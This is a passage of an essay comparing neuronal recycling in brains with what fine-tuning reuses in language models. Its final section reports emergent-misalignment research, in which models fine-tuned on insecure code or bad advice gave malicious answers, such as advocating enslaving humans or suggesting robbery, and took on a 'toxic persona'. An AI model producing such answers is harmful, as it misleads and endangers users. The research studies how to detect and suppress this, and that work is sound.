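Here wᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly the weights are protected. In the example, a large F for w and an F of zero for u would lead the network to the perfect solution. This resembles Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues' revised hypothesis, in which established columns keep their functions and reading recruits the labile ones. Nobody knows whether the cortex has an equivalent of F.

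Children naturally interleave new learning with old, since a six-year-old who spends the morning on letters still sees faces, chairs and dogs all day. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued in 1995 that the brain also replays memories, with the hippocampus reinstating recent experiences so that the cortex can learn them gradually among older ones. Keeping the photographs was therefore a reasonable choice for a model of schooling, but it makes the tiny loss in accuracy poor evidence that an old skill can last without practice. Studies of readers who continue to see faces have the same limitation.

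### A network that paid a price

Interleaved training can still weaken the old skill. *Topographic Neural Networks show neural recycling of labile units during reading acquisition*, a student thesis from Radboud University, used a network whose units have positions on a sheet. Training favours similar responses in neighbouring units, which lets patches form. CORnet-Z has no such pressure, so its word units are scattered. The thesis network was first trained on natural images, then for another 50 rounds with word images added.

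Word-selective units clustered, especially in the later layers. Some of these units had previously shown no preference for any category, but others had been selective for faces. Performance on other kinds of images got worse.

The recruitment of labile units fits the revised hypothesis, but the recruitment of face units looks like displacement. That is hard to reconcile with the data from the ten French children, whose future word patches hardly responded to faces. The loss may arise because requiring neighbouring units to be similar leaves the network fewer ways to add a new category. The cortex has a comparable constraint, since long connections take up space and energy, so the result deserves a follow-up. It doesn't appear to have been published as a paper, and a single thesis is weak evidence for any claim about what is lost in learning to read. The more recent studies of removal and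 of letter coding don't replace it, because they examine how a reading network works rather than which units it converted.

### Units tuned to quantity

Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network designed for visual object recognition*, trained a convolutional network to classify photographs and then, without training it on number, showed it between 1 and 30 dots. Surprisingly, about a tenth of the units in its last stage of feature detection had a preferred number. These units responded less to numbers further from their preferred one, and their tuning was broader for larger numbers, as Weber's law would suggest. The researchers varied the dots' size and spacing so that total area or density alone could not explain the result.

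Gwangsu Kim, Jaeson Jang and colleagues found number-tuned units in an untrained network with random weights (*Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, 2021).

Their explanation begins with units whose response rises or falls with the number of dots, as some of the monkey neurons do. For example, one unit might respond to one, two, three, four and five dots with 1, 3, 4, 4 and 4, and another with 4, 4, 4, 3 and 1. A unit in the next layer that adds these responses gets 5, 7, 8, 7 and 5, so it responds most strongly to three dots. Random weights will produce some such combinations in a large enough network.

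The number units in the untrained network weaken one inference from the animal evidence. Number-tuned neurons in a newborn would not prove that natural selection favoured a sense of quantity, because the general layout of a visual system might produce them anyway. But that layout doesn't explain why fish choose the larger shoal, because an animal also has to connect the number signal to what it does. In the untrained network, nothing used the number units until the researchers attached a program to read them.

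Percy Mistry, Anthony Strock and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to such units when a network learns to name quantities. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations in a biologically inspired neural network*, they trained a network with layers modelled on visual areas and the intraparietal sulcus to match pictures of dots with number labels. Training greatly changed the tuning of individual units and produced much sharper responses to number. By removing the units that were already tuned to number before training, the researchers found that the network's learned representations of number did not depend on them.

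That fits poorly with a simple version of recycling, in which the old number units would become the new ones. It fits better with the recordings in adults, where few neurons respond to both dots and digits. However, the labels in this experiment stood in for number words, and the pictures still showed dots. To simulate school arithmetic more closely, researchers could teach digits and exact sums to a network that already judges quantity, then test whether its errors still depend on the distance between numbers.

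### From networks to brains

CORnet-Z shows that one forward pass through a few layers is enough to code letters by their place in a word, without scanning from left to right. Testing whether the brain does the same requires brain data. Van Vliet, Rinkinen and colleagues found in *Convolutional networks can model the functional modulation of the MEG responses* that activity in a network trained on written words correlates with three components of the brain's magnetic signals during reading. This match supports the model, but networks with quite different internal codes might correlate with the same coarse signals.

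Pretraining on photographs is a poor substitute for evolution because the network acquires its "old" circuits through gradient descent, the same process that later teaches it to read. The experiment therefore can't separate what a brain inherits from what it learns in its first five years. ImageNet also contains menus, street signs and crossword puzzles, so the illiterate network had already been exposed to plenty of text, which may be why it had a few word units.

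The network also reads differently from a child. It was trained on 39,000 labelled pictures of each word, and it can name only the 1,000 words that have an output. A child who has learned the links between letters and sounds can attempt an invented word such as "lerm". CEA acknowledges that a fuller model would need input from speech sounds and connections that run backwards as well as forwards. *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* (2025) takes a step in this direction by fine-tuning an image network to produce representations of language too, then comparing its units selective for words, faces, bodies and places with those of a purely visual network.

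These experiments did not test for mirror confusion, which is the best evidence that reading inherits a limit from object recognition. Programmers often flip training photographs at random so that a network learns to ignore left and right. Agrawal and Dehaene turned this off because flipping the words would have produced mirror writing. To test for the inherited limit, they could flip only the photographs, train the network until it recognizes a cup whichever way the handle points, and then see whether it takes longer to learn to tell b from d than b from q.

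## Whether new goals, like new skills, are built on old circuits

Reading is a skill that can serve almost any goal, so how people learn to read doesn't explain where they get newer goals, such as becoming rich or having a good reputation.

### Skills, goals and the Stroop effect

A simple model of choice makes the difference between a skill and a goal exact. Suppose a person always takes the action a with the highest expected value:

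EV(a) = Σₒ P(o|a) × U(o)

Here o stands for each possible outcome, P(o|a) is the chance that action a leads to it, and U(o) is how much the person wants it for its own sake. A new skill changes P. Someone who learns to read a timetable is more likely to catch the train, but doesn't want to catch it any more than before. A new goal changes U, so the person starts using existing abilities to pursue something different. People don't actually calculate this sum, and they often acquire a new skill and a new goal together, as when a child who learns to read comes to love novels.

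In practice, how someone responds to an obstacle shows whether they have a goal. A person who wants coffee will try another café if the nearest one is closed. A skill by itself doesn't produce this persistence.

The Stroop effect is a good test of the distinction between skills and goals, because it shows a skill running without a goal. In 1935 the psychologist John Ridley Stroop asked 100 students to name the ink colours of 100 words, each of which spelled a different colour, such as "red" in green ink. They took 110 seconds on average, compared with 63 seconds for coloured squares. They couldn't help reading the words, even though doing so served no aim of theirs and slowed them down. They would not have lifted a cover that hid the words and left the colours visible, since the cover would have made the task easier.

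Practice alone can produce this effect. In a study published in 1988, Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar taught people to call unfamiliar shapes by colour names. After 20 days of practice, the shapes' names interfered when people tried to name the colours the shapes appeared in.

People's goals still make some difference. The Stroop effect shrinks when only one letter of each word is coloured, and grows when most of the words match their ink. But this shows only that goals can influence when a skill runs. Someone who saw a reader look at every sign in a street might wrongly conclude that the reader wanted to know what the signs said. It is just as easy to mistake a habit for a goal in a trained network.

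### A common scale of value

If goals depend on how much a person values different outcomes, any recycling that produces new goals should involve the circuits that assign value. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued in 2012 that the brain puts very different rewards on a common scale, which lets a person choose between an apple and a theatre ticket. The main candidate regions are the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and the striatum, a group of structures deep beneath the cortex.

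There is good evidence that some brain areas respond to many kinds of reward. *Economic value in the Brain*, a meta-analysis of 24 studies with 731 participants, found that activity in the lower part of the striatum rose with the amount people were willing to pay for an item. *Social and monetary reward learning engage overlapping neural substrates* compared people learning to win money with people learning to get smiles instead of angry faces. Both kinds of learning involved overlapping parts of the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

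*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* points out that an animal that values rewards on a common scale also needs to know which reward is on offer, because getting food and getting warm require different actions. It describes an experiment in which a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced activity over the same range in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain computes values at all, and think people may instead learn directly which action to take in each situation. If they are right, there may be no general valuation circuit for a new goal to reuse.

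### Where money fits

Money is a good test case because it is about as recent as writing. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, date it to the last 3,000 years or so, which they consider too short for people to have evolved an instinct for it. People from cultures without money also adopt it quickly when they move to one that uses it.

Sescousse, Redouté and Dreher (2010), in *The Architecture of Reward Value Coding in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex*, scanned 18 heterosexual men who could win either money (€1 to €12) or a much older kind of reward, a look at an erotic photograph. A symbol at the start of each trial showed which reward was possible, its size and its probability. After each win, the men rated their pleasure from 1 to 9.

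The ventral striatum, the midbrain and two other areas responded more strongly the more the men enjoyed a reward, whether it was money or the photographs. The orbitofrontal cortex responded to the two rewards in different places. Towards the front, its outer part responded only to money, and activity rose with the amount. Further back, it responded only to the photographs, more strongly when they were more explicit. The front part is thought to have evolved more recently.

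The men may have been responding to what they saw, since a win of money appeared as a picture of a safe. Sescousse and colleagues also looked at trials in which the men won nothing and saw a scrambled image. The same separation appeared, depending on which reward the men had hoped for. This largely rules out the pictures as the explanation, but hoping for money may also involve thinking about numbers, which hoping for an erotic photograph does not.

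This money region is not much like the visual word form area. Sescousse and colleagues note that other studies found a similar region for social rewards, so it may handle abstract or learned rewards in general. The separation is also less clear near the middle of the brain. In this experiment the medial orbitofrontal cortex responded only to erotic photographs, but *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* cites a study of 1,140 people in which the same region responded to winning money or sweets. *Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* concludes that the proposed division between older and newer rewards needs more evidence.

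Scans of adults also can't show how money came to activate these areas. Researchers would need to scan children before and after they learn what money is for, as Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues did with reading. If money recycles a circuit for older rewards, tissue that already responds to sweets should start to respond to coins.

### Tool or drug?

Lea and Webley suggest that money could motivate people as a tool or as a drug. If it is a tool, people value money only for what it buys. In the model of choice, U(money) is then zero, and people work for money because it makes other outcomes more likely. If it is a drug, money is attractive in itself, with U(money) above zero, because it sets off a response that evolved for something else, much as saccharin tastes sweet without providing energy.

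If people wanted money only for what it buys, it would not be a new goal. They would have to learn how money works, which is closer to a skill, but they would go on wanting food, shelter and company as before. So the question of whether goals can be recycled applies only to the desire for money beyond what it buys.

Lea and Webley think this part is real and draws on two older instincts, one for trading favours and one for playing with objects. The first evolved because people benefit from helping those who help them. They predict that people will manage money less well when it has no physical form, as with a credit card, because numbers in an account do not engage the play instinct. Stories of people who overspend with cards fit this, but cards also delay payment, which could explain the overspending on its own.

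The psychiatrist George Ainslie accepts that people value money beyond its uses but doubts that an instinct for trading or play explains this. He asks why such an instinct would make coins look larger than they are, or make people slow to notice that prices have risen. He thinks people get excited about anything that is hard enough to get and clearly worth having, including a sporting victory or a rare stamp. If he is right, money has no particular niche in Dehaene and Cohen's sense, since almost any scarce prize could have the same effect.

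Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe question the contrast between money and natural rewards. They cite scans of people who had missed one or two meals, in which craving food activated the dopamine system in a pattern like that of drug addicts waiting for a dose. The hypothalamus, which monitors the body's energy supply, became more active in people who had fasted for 36 hours. Ordinary appetite may therefore be partly separate from the need it evolved to serve, which would make it easier to understand how the same system could lead people to want money.

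The best candidate for an inherited limit comes from an experiment by Samuel McClure and colleagues, cited by Lea and Webley, in which people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The rewards were vouchers for an online bookshop, so even an "immediate" reward meant waiting days for a book. The offer of an immediate voucher still activated brain areas associated with immediate reward. This would make sense if the older circuit responded to a voucher as it would to the book itself, but people may also simply enjoy the certainty of having won.

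### How a coin could gain value

Ordinary learning can give value to something that had none. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which reproduced the baboons' main results with letter strings, describes how. When a coin is the only thing that predicts a reward of value R, the change in the coin's own value V reduces to

ΔV = α(R − V)

Suppose sweets are worth 10 to a child, a coin is worth nothing at first, and α, the speed of learning, is 0.5. The coin is worth 5 after the child has bought sweets once, 7.5 after the second purchase and 8.75 after the third. The sweets are still worth 10, because the rule does not lower the value of the older reward.

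The difference R − V is called a reward prediction error, and the brain seems to compute something similar for new and old rewards. Sescousse and colleagues estimated it as each man's pleasure rating minus the pleasure he could have expected, given the chance of winning and his earlier ratings. Activity in the ventral striatum rose with this difference for both money and photographs. But the difference was closely correlated with the rating itself (about 0.7), so it isn't certain which of the two the activity followed.

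This rule doesn't explain a miser who never spends anything. If the coin stopped buying sweets, R would be 0 and the coin's value would fall by half each time, to 4.4, then 2.2 and so on. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought money keeps its appeal partly because people have paired it with so many rewards that the appeal no longer depends on wanting any one of them. The personality psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that a motive can become independent of the one it grew from, which he called functional autonomy. Skinner's explanation predicts that money would slowly lose its appeal if it bought nothing, whereas a fully autonomous motive would last. Ainslie observes that a currency usually loses its emotional value some time after it becomes worthless. That fits ordinary learning better than full autonomy.

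### Reputation and the social brain

In "The Repurposed Social Brain" (2015), Carolyn Parkinson and Thalia Wheatley argue that human social intelligence reuses circuits that do simpler or non-social jobs in other species. According to the University of Cambridge's *Neural Repurposing*, they allow that this reuse could arise over evolution or within one lifetime through cultural training. So their theory covers both Anderson's redeployment and Dehaene and Cohen's recycling.

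Most of their argument, however, concerns social abilities. Dartmouth College's *What Separates Humans from the Rest of the Pack* (2015) gives online dating as an example of a modern challenge that people meet by repurposing old circuits. But people who date online use a new method to pursue an old goal. In a 2014 experiment, Parkinson, Wheatley and Shari Liu found that patterns of activity in the right parietal lobe for near and far objects could predict whether a person was looking at a close friend or an acquaintance. This suggests that people use a circuit for physical distance to keep track of relationships, but not that the circuit makes them want friends.

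Research on reputation bears more directly on goals. In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, 19 people received either money or signs that others thought well of them, and the two rewards activated overlapping parts of the striatum. Separate neurons lying side by side could have produced that overlap, so Wake and Izuma reanalysed the data in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*, comparing fine patterns of activity instead of overall levels. They found evidence that the two rewards share a code in parts of the striatum, including the left caudate nucleus. This is better evidence for a shared circuit than the original overlap, although it comes from the same 19 people. Reputation is less clearly a new goal, since people presumably cared what others thought of them long before money existed.

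### Does rejection reuse pain?

In 2003 Naomi Eisenberger and colleagues scanned people who believed they were playing a ball-tossing game with two others. When the others stopped throwing them the ball, activity increased in parts of the brain associated with the distress of physical pain, including the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and the anterior insula, a fold behind the temple. Eisenberger's team proposed that rejection uses an old pathway for pain. *Pain Processing after Social Exclusion and Its Relation to Rejection Sensitivity* notes that a later meta-analysis confirmed the response in the insula but not in the dorsal cingulate.

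*Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain* (2011) found that brain areas that process the bodily sensation of pain became active when people who had recently been through an unwanted break-up looked at a photograph of their former partner.

Some of the same researchers later changed their minds. In *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014) added 20 people to the original 40 and trained classifiers to recognise patterns of brain activity. The pain classifier distinguished painful heat from mild warmth in new people 92% of the time, but was near chance (59%) at distinguishing photographs of a former partner from those of a friend. The rejection classifier distinguished the photographs 80% of the time, but was near chance at distinguishing painful heat from warmth. People had rated the heat and the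 photographs as about equally unpleasant, so a difference in unpleasantness can't explain these results.

Woo and colleagues trained the pain classifier to separate heat from everything else, including photographs of former partners, which discouraged it from using anything pain and rejection had in common. But they also trained classifiers on small brain areas to separate pain only from warmth, or rejection only from photographs of friends, so these classifiers could use a shared pattern. In the dorsal cingulate and the anterior insula, classifiers trained on one experience still failed to detect the other. They succeeded in the striatum and several other areas, none of which is a main target of pain signals.

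The case for one circuit that produces both kinds of distress is therefore weak. Painkillers may reduce both, but Woo and colleagues suggest that this could reflect the body's general response to stress. In research on empathy, *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) found that feeling pain and seeing someone else in pain also produce separate patterns of brain activity.

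Even if rejection did use the pain circuit, that would be poor evidence that culture can recycle goals. Young mammals of many species cry when separated from their mothers, so the wish to avoid being left alone is probably far older than any human culture. Evolution could have built that wish on the pain circuit, which would be an example of Anderson's massive redeployment.

### Moral disgust

Disgust is a better case because it evolved at least partly to keep people from eating harmful things, while the acts people find morally disgusting vary a good deal between cultures. Hanah Chapman and colleagues reported in 2009 that the muscle that raises the upper lip became active when people tasted something unpleasant, looked at pictures of filth or received an unfair offer in a money game. But people might make the same face for different reasons.

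In 2024, Xianyang Gan and colleagues ran a test much like Woo and colleagues' and got the opposite result. They trained a model to predict from brain activity how disgusted people felt when looking at pictures, and it also worked for unpleasant tastes and unfair offers. Woo and colleagues had found no such transfer between pain and rejection. Some of what the disgust model detected may be negative feeling in general, since the patterns for disgust partly overlapped with those for fear and other unpleasant emotions.

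Moral disgust also seems to keep the older response's tendency to treat contact as contaminating. That tendency is sensible with rotten meat, because germs spread by contact. In studies by Carol Nemeroff and Paul Rozin, many people were also reluctant to wear a sweater that had belonged to an evil person, even after it had been washed. Cruelty doesn't spread by contact, so this looks like an error carried over from the older response, rather like a child's confusion of b and d. But people may also dislike what the sweater stands for, which would not require a circuit for avoiding germs.

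The effect of disgust on moral judgement is smaller than early studies suggested. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled experiments in which researchers disgusted people with something irrelevant, such as a bad smell, and then asked them to judge wrongdoing. Disgust made the judgements only slightly harsher, and the effect vanished when Landy and Goodwin corrected for unpublished results. People can apparently feel disgust at an unfair act without needing it to decide that the act is wrong.

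### New goals alongside old ones

Dehaene and Cohen proposed neuronal recycling to explain skills, and only part of their proposal applies to goals. People seem to learn new goals using valuation circuits that evolved for older rewards, and money and moral disgust are plausible examples of limits inherited from those circuits. But nobody has found a patch of valuation cortex that is as specific to a cultural goal as the visual word form area is to words, or observed one forming. The striatum can respond to almost anything a person learns to want, so it is a much less restrictive niche than the one proposed for letters.

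The evidence also favours the view that new goals attach to old ones rather than replace them. Sescousse and colleagues' participants had presumably valued money since childhood, but they enjoyed the erotic photographs about as much as their winnings, and their brains responded to both. The study's support for this view is limited because the researchers had excluded two men with little interest in sex and asked the others to abstain for a day before the scan. But everyday life supports the same conclusion, since rich people still get hungry and people disgusted by corruption still avoid rotten meat.

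A new goal can nevertheless control what a person does without removing the old one. In the model of choice, someone on hunger strike values a political aim more than food, although the value of food, U(food), may be higher than ever. An observer who saw only the strike might conclude that the desire for food had gone. The observer would have to see what the striker does once the new goal no longer applies to know whether the old goal was lost or only outweighed. Hunger strikers usually eat again when their demands are met.

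## What fine-tuning reuses in a language model

Dehaene and Cohen's question also applies to language models. Researchers can ask whether fine-tuning builds new circuits or redirects existing ones. Unlike neuroscientists, they can save a copy of a model before fine-tuning and compare it with the fine-tuned version weight by weight.

The earlier copy is often a base model, which has only been pretrained. Developers then change it in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

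### Signs of old and new machinery

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across this list, and many directions seem to correspond to concepts, such as a topic or a tone. To test what a direction v does, researchers add some multiple of it to the activations h while the model writes:

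h′ = h + αv

They call this steering, and α sets its strength.

If fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms, a direction taken from the base model should control the new behaviour in the fine-tuned model. If it builds new ones, the fine-tuned model should use some directions that the base model lacks. Weight changes are weaker evidence. Reuse should require fewer or smaller changes than building new mechanisms, but a small change to an important weight can affect a network's behaviour far more than a large change elsewhere.

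Early studies suggested that fine-tuning mostly redirects existing abilities. Samyak Jain and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning small models on artificial tasks mostly added a thin "wrapper" around abilities the models still had. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models tracked which object was in which box with the same circuit as their base model, but more effectively. But each study covered a narrow set of tasks, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) still describe conclusive evidence as elusive in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

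### How a model learns to backtrack

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. They often backtrack, writing something like "Wait" and trying another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this behavior in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning the base model Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning written by a larger model.

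Ward and colleagues collected the reasoning model's work on 300 problems and had another language model, GPT-4o, mark where the reasoning model backtracked. They gave the same text to both the base model and the reasoning model and recorded the activations. For each model, they subtracted the average activation across the text from the average shortly before backtracking. The best results came from layer 10 of 32, about 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked.

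The direction from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as the reasoning model's own direction did. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Neither made the base model backtrack. Apparently, the base model already had a signal that was stronger before a change of mind, and fine-tuning made that signal cause backtracking.

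This is closer to Anderson's redeployment than to neuronal recycling, because the signal stays much the same and the rest of the network uses it differently. The direction is only part of the mechanism. It was active in much text unrelated to backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though the direction had a much larger effect.

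The result may not extend to reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. This model was trained to imitate another model's reasoning, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) concludes that models trained in these two ways learn fundamentally different things.

### How few weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model. The sets of weights changed in two runs with different random seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with the 37% expected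 by chance. Pretraining therefore seems to influence where later changes occur.

However, a small percentage can still be many weights. More than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning left 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights unchanged, but the model has 671 billion weights, so about 94 billion changed. These changes were spread across nearly all layers and could affect almost every independent combination of signals within them.

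Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the number of weights that change depends mostly on how closely the training text resembles what the model would already write, so reinforcement learning itself may not be the reason so few change. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while a common form of preference training left only about 7% unchanged when its examples were unlike the model's usual writing. This pattern fits redirection, since a model should need less change to write what it already tends to write.

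Rounding also hides some changes. These models store weights in a low-precision format called bfloat16, which loses changes smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the limit is about 0.00008, while *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives a typical learning rate of 0.000003. It cites a finding that training entirely at higher precision removes the pattern of sparse changes. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding exaggerates this pattern but doesn't cause it, because reinforcement learning tends to avoid the weights that contribute most to the pretrained model's structure.

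Different training runs may change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning do not converge on shared directions of change, and that more of their weights change as training continues. These results suggest that reinforcement learning usually makes small adjustments to a pretrained model, but counting the adjustments can't show whether they redirect an old circuit or build a new one.

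### Bad code and bad behaviour

Backtracking and reading are skills, but the fine-tuning result that looks most like a change of goals is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and one advocated enslaving humans.

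According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The effect therefore depends on the circumstances in which the model learns to write insecure code, as well as on the code itself.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect with bad advice. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect advice in any one subject produced broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting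 money.

The models might have been imitating the tone of the examples, which were written by a language model instructed to be wrong. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, giving it no bad examples, only a score that was higher for incorrect answers. It still became broadly misaligned in many of the subjects tested.

The new training may also weaken earlier safety training, but that can't fully explain the misalignment. When the researchers fine-tuned both on bad advice, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. In the reinforcement learning experiments, models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it, so safety training may offer some protection.

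### Characters learned from text

Wang and colleagues think pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes a malicious character more likely. In a simplified version of this idea, the probability that the model gives answer y to question x is

P(y|x) = Σ_c P(c) × P(y|x, c)

where c stands for each character the model might imitate. Suppose a helpful assistant gives a bad answer 1% of the time, a villain does so 50% of the time, and the villain starts with a probability of 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, each bad answer in the training data multiplies the odds of the villain by 50. Three of them raise the odds from about 1 in 1,000 to 125 to 1. The villain then answers questions on every subject.

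Gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and the experiments used thousands of examples. But the Bayesian model explains why fine-tuning on insecure code is harmless when the requests are educational. A helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a class, so the code hardly changes the odds that the assistant is helpful.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then used 44 questions to find the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and steered the original GPT-4o with each one.

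The feature that affected misalignment most was named the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other strong features were related to sarcasm. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning models also sometimes wrote about playing a different character, such as "AntiGPT", in their reasoning.

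Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar directions without a sparse autoencoder. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method starts from a written description of a trait. It averages the model's activations when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't, then subtracts the second average from the first to get a "persona vector." Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait during training or to suppress it. But the method finds only traits someone has thought to describe, and if the vector comes from a model that already follows instructions, researchers can't tell from it whether the trait came from pretraining.

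Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models with 5,400 training examples in each of medicine, law and security. They asked each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had a language model grade the answers. Harmless training in the same subjects produced misaligned answers at most 0.42% of the time. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers after harmful training. It also gives the highest rate the researchers achieved by steering a harmlessly trained model with a single feature while keeping at least 90% of its answers coherent.

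| Model | Misaligned answers after harmful training | Misaligned answers from steering one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 62% |

Steering with random features had almost no effect, so general disturbance of the models doesn't explain the results. But only about a fifth of the features that looked relevant produced misalignment, and labels such as "villain" come partly from the researchers' judgement.

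To find out where these features might come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated them. They found stories about villains, accounts of coercion and cynical opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on these pages often made the models incoherent and did not reliably make them misaligned. A language model then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the pages. Models trained on 1,000 of these pairs gave misaligned answers up to about 10% of the time and few incoherent ones.

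Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant. An assistant's answer in a villain's manner would do this, while a web page about the villain would not. This would be redirection in a fairly strict sense. However, the difference in their effects could also come from the style of machine-written text, and the researchers did not have the models' pretraining data.

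### Features that appear only after fine-tuning

The methods behind the persona results are better at finding existing features than new ones. A sparse autoencoder can describe activity only with the features in its dictionary, and Wang and colleagues built theirs from pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which existing features become stronger or weaker, but not which features form during fine-tuning.

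A crosscoder is designed to avoid this problem. It learns one dictionary for two models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. If a feature's direction has zero length in the base model, the feature seems to belong only to the fine-tuned one. Minder and colleagues used crosscoders to compare the base model Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The standard method found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but for most of them, the base model had the same information. The training method had either shrunk the feature's direction in the base model to zero or divided the information among other features.

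An improved crosscoder found features that were much more specific to the chat model. Some responded to harmful requests, others to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. To test how much these features mattered, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Near the start of a response, adding the half of the features most specific to the chat model closed about 50% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, compared with 6% for the other half.

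This is the best evidence here that fine-tuning adds something. But a crosscoder can't tell a new feature from an old one that has started to respond in different situations, which is the distinction that matters for reuse. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when a voxel starts to respond to words. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) improved the method for narrow fine-tuning and found directions that caused the new behaviour in ten test models, including some with emergent misalignment. Showing that a direction causes a behaviour doesn't establish whether the direction formed before or during fine-tuning.

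These open models are all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger models may have more existing features to redirect, or may get enough fine-tuning to develop more new ones.

### Can reinforcement learning add an ability?

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model actually does, so it might be limited to making existing abilities more reliable. One way to check is to give the base model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

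pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that succeeds in 2% of attempts will probably fail on a single try, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models often match their trained versions when both are allowed enough attempts. This suggests that training mostly made successful answers more common.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the result depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451, and the other adds three to the first digit, so 23451 becomes 53451. All three models did each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each.

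After reinforcement learning, the two Qwen models still solved none. The third model, Gemma-3-1B, succeeded on 48% of its attempts. It could improve because, according to its training records, it had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before reinforcement learning, so there were some correct answers to reward. When Qu first gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 worked examples of combined operations, reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 6% to 45%. The share of problems it solved within 64 attempts also rose, from 18% to 48%, so training enabled it to solve some problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts.

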